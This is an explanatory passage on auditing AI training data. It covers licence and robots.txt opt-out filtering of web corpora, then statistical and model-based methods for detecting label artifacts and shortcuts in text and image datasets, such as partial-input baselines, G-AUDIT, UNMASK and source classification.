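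For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues ran a simple text search over 52 Common Crawl snapshots. They expected many false positives, so they examined the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where a Creative Commons licence covered all the content. This procedure also favours large sites.

They were also concerned about licence laundering, where someone republishes a copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to do so. They therefore rejected two popular sources, OpenAlex (an index of papers) and YouTube Commons (a collection of video transcripts). In place of YouTube Commons, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed the videos themselves.

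The German Commons includes both sources. YouTube Commons alone supplies 14.5 billion tokens, or 73% of the 19.9 billion that Gienapp and colleagues list as web text in their overview. Applying the Common Pile's standard would have removed most of the German Commons' modern everyday language, even though both teams accept the same kinds of licence.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, accept more uncertainty to get more text. They include pages from a list of government and international domains, arguing that reuse is low-risk even without an explicit licence. They also include a list of openly licensed websites. They keep other pages if they contain phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrases such as "all rights reserved". This keyword search could accept the website with the openly licensed icons if its footer had no phrase like "all rights reserved".

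The search for licence notices covered existing web corpora such as Nemotron-CC, whose text had already been through an extractor. Extractors often delete footers, so the search could miss a licence notice placed there.

### Opt-outs on news sites

Most web corpora don't require pages to have a licence, but some leave out sites that have objected to AI training. Sites usually signal their objection with a robots.txt rule that disallows a named crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. Compliance with these rules is voluntary.

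Reliable news sites opt out of AI crawling far more often than unreliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, then checked their robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
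| Sites with a valid robots.txt | 3,179 | 493 |
| Share of these that block at least one AI crawler entirely | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |

The percentages leave out sites without a robots.txt file, so the gap is not due to misinformation sites lacking one. Among all working sites, 58% of the reputable ones and 7% of the misinformation sites block an AI crawler. The gap has also grown. In archived copies from September 2023, 23% of reputable sites had such a rule. By May 2025 nearly 60% did, while the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10%.

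A site that blocks one AI crawler can still end up in a corpus collected by another. More than half of the reputable sites blocked GPTBot, but only 40–50% blocked CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl. For a corpus built from Common Crawl, a developer who removes every site that blocks any AI crawler will therefore lose more news than one who removes only the sites that block CCBot.

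### Who sets the signal

An opt-out doesn't always reflect a decision by the website's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites from five countries in October 2026, using domain lists from Common Crawl. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda compared the websites' files with website providers' templates and estimated that providers' default settings accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15–20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

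Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default setting allows search engines but disallows AI training, and archived files suggest that the company introduced this signal in August or September 2026. About 60% of the Czech shops that Lawenda identified as using Shoptet's template carry this signal. Without the template, the opt-out rate would be 0.84% in the Czech Republic and 0.88% in Slovakia. When a provider leaves the opt-out off by default, the owners of at most 2.1% of its sites switch it on.

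A Czech corpus filtered by these signals would lose online shops in particular, because of a choice made by one company, Shoptet. Shoptet adds a general line about AI training instead of naming individual crawlers, so a filter that looks only for crawler names would keep the shops.

The domain lists also miss many opt-outs, because Common Crawl does not collect sites that block its crawler, CCBot. To estimate how many, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of the reachable sites on Common Crawl's list, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.78% of those not on it. The list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Sites that block CCBot explain the difference, since other opt-outs were similarly common in both groups.

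### Removing earlier copies

Common Crawl checks robots.txt when it visits a site, so its archive still contains pages from sites that objected later. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open language models from Switzerland, describes how its developers removed these pages. They retrieved the January 2025 robots.txt files for the million English and the million non-English domains with the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked content from all crawls from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

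If the developers could not obtain a robots.txt file, they treated the text as usable. Defunct websites therefore stay in the corpus, since nobody can add an opt-out to them. Smaller domains outside the two lists also stay. The filter can increase the share of old and obscure websites even if their owners would have objected.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares two filtering rules for MINT-1T, a collection of web documents with images. Excluding domains known to have opted out removes about 2% of the collection, while keeping only domains covered by the developers' robots.txt database would remove about 96%. These figures don't show which subjects each rule affects. The developers could not apply the filter to image collections that record only where each image is hosted, since the host may not own the image.

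### Why the overall mix barely changed

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how respecting opt-outs changes FineWeb-Edu. They removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the corpus by 8%. The proportions of topics and formats hardly changed, though news articles and texts on science and technology became less common and personal blogs more common.

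They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The average score on ten general benchmarks was 42.5% with the full corpus and 42.8% without the sites that had opted out. To simulate a future in which all news publishers object, they removed another 1,158 publishers, which accounted for about 4% of the remaining tokens. The average score was then 42.6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

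The model trained without the opted-out sites did, however, do worse on more specialised tests: questions about information from tables and lists, and false statements designed to mislead language models. In a separate experiment, adding the medical text that publishers had withheld improved a model's medical knowledge.

Fan and colleagues' results are compatible with the high opt-out rate among reputable news sites, because the 60% figure is a share of sites and the 8% figure is a share of tokens in a corpus where news is a small part. Most sites do not opt out, though large ones do so more often. Lawenda cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues that found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains supplying the most text, but on only 3.4% of randomly chosen domains.

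Copies of news articles can also remain in a corpus after the opted-out sites are removed. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a document from the *New York Times* website. Removing the opted-out sites reduced these matching documents' share of the corpus only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Much of the factual content therefore probably remained available from other sites.

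However, a topic can keep almost the same share of a corpus while its sources become less reliable. Suppose 5% of a corpus is news, with 90% of that news from reputable sites and 10% from misinformation sites. If opt-outs remove 60% of the reputable text and 9% of the misinformation, the corpus shrinks by less than 3%, but misinformation rises from 10% to 20% of the remaining news. Fan and colleagues sorted documents by topic and format, which would not reveal such a change. FineWeb-Edu had also already been filtered for educational value, so it may contain less misinformation than an ordinary web corpus. Applying the news-site ratings before and after removing the opt-outs, and counting tokens instead of sites, would show whether the change occurred.

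## Auditing a labelled dataset

It makes sense to start an audit of a labelled dataset with checks that need only the recorded data, and to leave the laborious tests on a trained model until last.

| Step | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Which recorded attributes predict the label and are readable from the example | Anything nobody recorded |
| Partial-input baseline | That part of the input contains clues to the label | That the rest is clean, or that models use the clues |
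| Single features in text | Which words or patterns occur too often with one label | Whether the connection is legitimate |
| Tests on a trained model | Whether this model relies on a suspected artifact | What a different model would do |

### Metadata: utility and detectability

In tabular data, the first thing to look for is a column that reveals the label. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public datasets for predicting which borrowers will default, automatically tests for this whenever its data change. One test computes each numeric column's AUC, which measures how well the column alone ranks defaulters above non-defaulters. A column fails if its AUC is above 0.95 or below 0.05, because it then separates the two groups almost perfectly. Other tests look for ID numbers, missing values that help predict the label, and a link between the label and an example's position in the file, which can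 arise when someone joins sources end to end. The audit admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven, two of them because a column revealed the label.

A model trained on images usually doesn't receive the metadata, so G-AUDIT, the method that Drenkow and colleagues developed, measures an attribute's detectability as well as its utility. Utility is the mutual information between an attribute A and the label Y:

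MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust the result for the agreement that would arise by chance.

To measure detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They rotate the training and test portions so that every image gets a prediction from a network that did not train on it.

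The network could also predict an attribute by recognising the disease. If one clinic supplied most of the cancer cases, for instance, a network that recognises cancer could guess the clinic without detecting any mark left by its camera. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for each label. They don't do so when the input is a cause of the label, because separating by label could then create a false link. Suppose injuries and disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so the two appear connected.

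Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size score high on both utility and detectability, which makes them the most likely shortcuts. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the network probably inferred the original size from traces of the camera or clinic. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but has no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it to predict cancer in this dataset. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours, but G-AUDIT doesn't measure this. Age has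 some utility but is hard to detect from the image.

The audit left out images with missing attribute values. This could hide an artifact if, say, one clinic never recorded skin colour and also supplied most of the malignant cases.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage an attribute with that score could do. They added an obvious marker to the images and made it match the label, then flipped it in randomly chosen images to lower its utility. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it twice, first with the marker as in training and then with the marker reversed so that it always indicated the wrong label. The classifier's AUC dropped by about 0.2 when the marker's utility equalled that of the highest-scoring attributes. This is a rough worst case, since traces of a camera are less obvious than the marker and would rarely indicate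 the wrong label in every image.

Someone who knows the subject still has to interpret the scores. A second audit covered 5,201 excerpts from medical records labelled for stigmatising language. Clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty could treat patients differently by race or sex.

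### Why rare artifacts get low scores

Mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, so it can be low for an attribute that is nearly decisive where it occurs. In the hypothetical dataset with photographers' tags on 200 of 1,000 horse pictures and 4 of 4,000 other pictures, the uncertainty about the label is

H(Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Among the 204 tagged pictures, 98% show horses, and the remaining uncertainty is only 0.14 bits. Among the 4,796 untagged ones, 17% show horses, and it is 0.65 bits. The average is

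H(Y | A) = (204 / 5,000) × 0.14 + (4,796 / 5,000) × 0.65 ≈ 0.63 bits,

so the mutual information is about 0.09 of the label's 0.72 bits, or 13%. An attribute that divides the dataset into equal halves, with 34% horses in one and 6% in the other, scores about the same (0.10 bits), although neither of its values comes close to settling the label.

The score is close to zero for a rarer tag. If 20 horse pictures had a tag and no other picture did, the tag's mutual information would be only 0.009 bits, and it would probably rank near the bottom by utility. Yet this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the chance that 20 randomly chosen pictures all show horses is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

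An audit should list, for each value of each attribute, how many examples have it and what share of them have each label. A rare artifact has little effect on average accuracy in the original dataset, but it can cause many errors on data from a website or hospital where it is common.

### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline needs no metadata. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure:

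1. Choose a part of the input.
2. Reduce every training and test example to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

If the chosen part shouldn't be enough to determine the label but the model clearly beats guessing, the part contains unintended clues.

The best-known example comes from language inference, the task in MNLI. To create the dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label describes the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It also tested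 MNLI, which has more varied text.

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, same types of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, other types of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that, on six of ten datasets, a model given only the hypothesis significantly outperformed always predicting the most common label.

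Some of the clues probably came from the workers' instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of the label for true sentences. Workers also had their own habits, such as writing that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. DIIN, one of the best models at the time, scored 93.4% on the examples that the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much DIIN relied on the clues.

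Datasets written by language models can also contain label-correlated artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all now long outdated. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86–96% on the resulting datasets and 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the word "swimming" 16,281 times in 133,629 training examples, and 92% of the time the label was "contradiction". Checking the labels would not have revealed this, because in samples of 300 pairs the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

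### Images without their subject

For images, the auditor hides the labelled object, as in the experiment with blacked-out lungs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained networks on only the backgrounds of pictures from nine broad ImageNet classes. The networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, though part of this reflects real associations, such as fish living in water.

The right baseline for a network's accuracy is the score from always giving the most common label, which can be far above 50% even when there are only two labels. In the test set of BreastMNIST, a collection of breast ultrasound images, 114 of the 156 images are not malignant, so always answering "not malignant" scores 73.08%. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks on small crops of BreastMNIST images that often left out the tumour. The best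 accuracy on crops was 75.64%, compared with 88.46% for full images, and the paper treats the crop result as evidence of bias. That result is only four more correct images than the baseline, which could easily be chance. One network, VGG16, scored exactly the baseline on almost every type of crop.

Cropping out the background may not remove a bias revealed by training a classifier on the background alone. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) trained a plant disease classifier on a few background pixels per picture, then compared leaf-only and background-only versions of the pictures to show this. Lighting and camera settings, for example, affect the leaf too.

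A related test is to train a model on full images and then evaluate it on the background alone. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), networks trained on the farm image dataset OpenSprayer averaged 93.4% on full test images and 70.2% on patches that were mostly background. This test gives some evidence of what a model trained on full images has learned, whereas training on the background alone only measures what the background contains.

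### Training on the test set

If a benchmark comes without training data, its test set can be used for both training and testing. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* for benchmarks that ask questions about pictures or videos. They divided the questions into five groups, trained a language model on the text and answers of four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every question. They never gave the model the pictures or videos. They then compared its score with its score before this training.

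| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench were generated from templates, which left strong patterns in the answers. More than half the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

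Comparing a model's accuracy before and after training on other questions from the same test separates patterns in the test from knowledge the model already had. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, but training a smaller model on other MMMU questions didn't improve its accuracy. GPT-4o was therefore probably using general knowledge. Questions that can be answered this way are a poor test of vision, but this flaw is not an artifact of how the answers are distributed.

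### When a partial-input baseline finds nothing

A poor score doesn't mean that a dataset is clean, because some clues are visible only in the full input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to both sentences of SNLI examples:

| | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise code A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise code C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
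| Premise code E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence's code alone gives any information about the label. A model that reads both codes can find the label without understanding either sentence.

To look for such combinations in the original SNLI, they gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For example, given the word "camera", it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In the most similar training examples, children were smiling at cameras.

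*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a good score shows that a clue exists, but not that models given the full input use it.

### Words that predict a label too well

Partial-input baselines show that there are clues, but often not what they are. For text, Gardner and colleagues test each word separately. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a particular label, they compute

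z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. The formula divides the deviation by its typical size under pure chance.

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing that many at the usual threshold would produce hundreds of false positives. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, so a word's z-score has to exceed about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artifact if more than about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while for a word that occurs 10,000 times the cutoff is about 36%.

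Applying the formula to counts that Proebsting and Poliak published for part of SNLI gives:

| Word | Label | Occurrences | Share with label | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | Contradiction | 1,747 | 84% | 45 |
| Nobody | Contradiction | 592 | 93% | 31 |
| vacation | Neutral | 141 | 94% | 15 |
| balances | Entailment | 11 | 82% | 3.4 |

A ranking by share alone would put "vacation" first and give "balances" almost the same weight as "sleeping". The test rejects "balances" because 11 occurrences are too few. It also detects words with a slight but reliable association with a label, such as "to" and "for", which had the highest z values for "neutral" in the full dataset. The same formula would detect the 20 tagged horse pictures that mutual information almost misses.

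Because z grows with the square root of n, even a tiny imbalance becomes statistically significant in a large enough dataset. An auditor should therefore look at the share as well as z to judge whether an artifact is big enough to matter.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models had learned these associations. They gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z values to the 50 with the lowest. The model assigned the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a complete sentence.

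The test can't determine which correlations are a problem. In an example from Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail with reviewers who dislike pizza, while "amazing" is much more dependable. Eisenstein argues that telling such cases apart takes knowledge of the subject, which word counts can't supply.

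### Finding patterns and checking whether a model uses them

Some artifacts involve more than one word, such as a long sentence or an overlap between two sentences. UNMASK, the method by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for these automatically and then tests whether a particular model relies on them:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false, for instance whether the second sentence contains a negation.
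2. The method runs these programs on one part of the data, keeps patterns that are linked to a label, and checks that the link also holds in another part.
3. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different label. A model that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict the associated label more often there.
4. A language model edits the pattern out while preserving the correct label, and another checks the edit. If the classifier then assigns a lower probability to the associated label, it was relying on the pattern.

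In MNLI, one strongly predictive pattern failed the last step because neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. The pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio was 10, meaning that the odds of the associated label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. "Never" alone had an odds ratio of only 2.86.

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two sets of film reviews, where words that express an opinion are legitimate evidence. The patterns it found had average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 it could test passed the last step, because predictions hardly changed when an edit removed the words but kept the opinion.

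In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of the sentence, and the method often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one pattern.

### Heatmaps and SpRAy

For images, an auditor can inspect heatmaps like those that exposed the copyright tag on the horses, but looking through thousands of them is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

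1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that this calculation produces. If there are four clearly separate groups, the first four are close to zero and the fifth is much larger.
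5. Have a person inspect the groups.

SpRAy found four groups of "horse" heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking both picture formats to the same shape distorts them differently. If so, SpRAy might fail to group a mark that appears in a different place in each picture. It is also less suited to artifacts that cover the whole image, such as compression traces or scanner noise.

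A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is but not what it consists of, so it cannot by itself establish that a model relies on an artifact. Relevance over the lungs in an X-ray could come from signs of disease or from scanner noise in that area. Feng and colleagues point out that explanation methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one, so the two sometimes behave differently. Even if the heatmap correctly highlights a tag, the rest of the picture may contain enough evidence for the same prediction.

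Most heatmap studies examine images one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that they rarely include statistical tests across a whole dataset, and proposes a method that does. Such a test would show whether a pattern extends beyond a few striking examples, but directly testing whether a model relies on that pattern requires changing the input.

### Removal and insertion tests

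A removal test edits a suspected artifact out of examples that have it, and an insertion test adds it to examples that don't. Everything else should stay the same. The results are most informative together:

| | Removal changes the prediction | Removal changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion changes the prediction** | The model relies on the artifact | The artifact can mislead the model, but other evidence is often sufficient |
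| **Insertion changes little** | The artifact matters only in combination with something else | No sign of reliance |

The horse tag belongs in the top left cell, at least for the pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited. The letters on COVID-19 X-rays are closer to the top right cell, since swapping them between a negative and a positive X-ray greatly raised the negative one's score but didn't turn the positive one negative.

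An auditor should repeat the tests on many examples and report the average change. Editing can leave its own traces, so the auditor should also make a comparable edit that doesn't involve the artifact, such as pasting in a random patch of the same size. *Noise or Signal* includes this kind of control when it tests backgrounds. It pastes objects onto backgrounds from the same class and onto backgrounds from random classes, then compares accuracy on the two sets. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference mostly reflects the choice of background.

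Similar tests work for text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* examines language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of that work but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

Some artifacts, such as a camera's colour balance, are hard to edit because an auditor can't cut them out of a photograph like a tag. The auditor can instead compare a model's accuracy on examples with and without the artifact, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did for chest drains, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

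### Attributes nobody recorded

G-AUDIT would have missed the copyright tags in PASCAL VOC because the annotators had no field for them. The main limit of any metadata audit is that it only covers recorded attributes. People can add other attributes by hand, but this is slow and only works for attributes they already suspect. For the study of chest drains, two data science students without experience of medical images learned what drains look like, labelled X-rays independently and discussed their disagreements. They continued until they had 300 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain.

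Recording where each example came from helps auditors detect some artifacts that nobody has identified. If a network can identify the hospital from an X-ray, and the hospital predicts the diagnosis, auditors have found a risk even if nobody knows that the cause is the style of a corner marker. This check would not reveal a mark that varies within a hospital.

Automated discovery is meant to find attributes that nobody has thought of. SpRAy does this by grouping heatmaps, and the vision-language model that described skin images identified coloured patches without being told about them. For text, UNMASK uses a language model to propose patterns.

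Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, to check how much UNMASK finds. People had separately marked which of eight demographic groups each comment mentioned, and these mentions are correlated with toxicity. Without access to the marks, UNMASK produced ten patterns that together covered every group except "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words by their association with the label had only insults in its top ten and found none of the groups.

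A method for discovering artifacts can find only those it can represent. UNMASK, for example, expresses each pattern as a short program, which can count list items or words but can't easily capture a topic or a writing style. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers marked as better or worse, it found that apologetic refusals and certain formatting predicted the marks. In the part about following precise instructions, however, none of its 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. That part may contain no superficial clues, or it may contain clues that a short program can't express.

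## Auditing a pretraining corpus that has no labels

A pretraining corpus has no labels to test attributes against, and nobody can read more than a tiny part of it. An auditor can still count what it contains, train a classifier to recognise each document's source, and compare the documents a filter keeps with those it removes. The website, source dataset or filter decision then serves as the label.

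### Counting websites, phrases and lengths

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a set of tools, WIMBD, and used it to examine ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. For attributes with a manageable number of values, such as document length or source website, WIMBD counts each value exactly. Long phrases and whole documents have too many possible values to hold in memory, so WIMBD converts each one to a short code and counts the codes. Different texts occasionally share a code, which makes these counts slightly less accurate. The researchers used a machine with 224 CPUs and 882 gigabytes of memory, and a separate search index to retrieve documents.

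"What's In My Big Data?" found that about half the documents in the corpus RedPajama were duplicates. The most frequent one, with some 214,000 copies, was a template for entries from an index of plant names. In OSCAR, another web corpus, 1.8 million documents were the same notice that visitors must register before logging in.

Document lengths are easy to count and should vary smoothly, so a spike at one length suggests a template or truncation. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile, an older mixed corpus, are exactly 8,194 characters long because they come from a set of mathematics problems truncated to that length. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but spikes in its document lengths revealed pages from a telephone directory site that differed only in the phone number. RedPajama's 3,877 empty documents all come from its collection of scientific papers, which suggests that source was processed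 incorrectly.

Counts by website and date show whose habits a corpus is likely to contain. No website supplies as much as 0.05% of C4, but one domain that hosts pictures for online shops accounts for about 6% of LAION-2B-en, a collection of captioned images. *Dolma* (2024) reports a WIMBD analysis of a three-trillion-token corpus. Most documents dated from 2020 to 2022, and Google's patent site supplied the most tokens, followed by two publishers of scientific journals.

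An auditor who already suspects a phrase needs a fast way to look it up. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that lists every position in a corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase, whatever its length, are therefore next to each other, and a program can count them by finding the first and the last. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the 5 trillion tokens of Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 combined. These corpora contain at least 2 quadrillion different sequences of tokens, far too many to count in advance.

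### Counting topics and formats

Web pages don't come with a reliable record of their topic or format. *Organize the Web* introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. Its developers wrote the definitions and revised them after checking how a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, applied them. Labelling an entire corpus with that model would have been too expensive, so they trained two small classifiers to imitate it, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

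The small classifiers labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of 0.10 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. Grouping the pages automatically by similarity produced 24 clusters that matched the topics fairly well (0.46) but the formats poorly (0.13), and using 576 clusters made little difference. An auditor who relies on automatic clusters may therefore overlook differences in format, which include many of the artifacts left by templates and extraction tools.

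Separate counts of topics and phrases can't show whether a phrase is tied to a topic. For that, the auditor has to count how often they occur together. *Organize the Web* does this for topics and formats with normalised pointwise mutual information, and the same formula works for a phrase a and a topic b:

NPMI(a; b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / log [1 / P(a, b)].

Suppose 1% of documents contain a certain footer, 5% are about health, and 0.5% fit both descriptions. If the footer and topic were unrelated, only 0.05% would, so the combination is ten times as common as expected. The normalized pointwise mutual information is log 10 / log 200, or 0.43, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. The auditor can then retrieve some of the documents with both to see whether the footer comes from one company's template.

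### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Counting only covers attributes that an auditor thinks to count. Source classification avoids this limit by training a model to predict which dataset an example came from, using whatever features distinguish the datasets. Torralba and Efros introduced the idea in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They showed that a classifier could tell the image datasets of the time apart, and that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

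Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the web) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl). A network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

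Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three imitation datasets to check that the high score did not come from the procedure itself. A network could memorise small training sets, but it scored only about 33% on new images.

They also tested whether the network relied on technical traces such as compression. When they trained and tested it on images with altered colours, noise or blur, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and it was still 68.4% on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. However, a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the human score, although it could hardly have recognised the content of the pictures better than people did.

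### Image size survives resizing

This puzzle led Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, to look for a simpler clue. They noticed that typical image sizes differed across the three collections, and that resizing every image to the same dimensions leaves traces of its original size. Detectors of AI-generated images had learned to use the same traces.

They trained three networks to distinguish the collections, with accuracies of 84–87%, and then ran several tests:

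- They gave the networks computer-generated textures that showed nothing at all. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.
- They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224. Accuracy fell to 68–72%.
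- They shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89%, more than networks trained on the images themselves.

The textures are the clearest evidence, because they have no content that could explain the choice, but they don't show how heavily a network relies on size when a picture also contains a recognisable scene. The other two tests are harder to interpret, because shrinking an image removes details of its subject along with the traces of resizing, and the difference images still contain the outlines of objects.

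To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used the image model DINOv2, which learned to give similar features to different crops and sizes of the same picture. They simplified its features to 20 numbers per image and sorted the images into three clusters by similarity, without using the dataset names. They then matched clusters to datasets in whichever way gave the highest accuracy:

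accuracy = max over π of (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ = π(cᵢ)],

where N is the number of images, dᵢ is the dataset of image i, cᵢ is its cluster, and π pairs each cluster with a different dataset. The result was 46.95%. With five collections instead of three, it was 31.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten types of object, the same method recovered the types with 82% accuracy. The researchers describe the scores for the web collections as near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

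### Does a low clustering score mean similar content?

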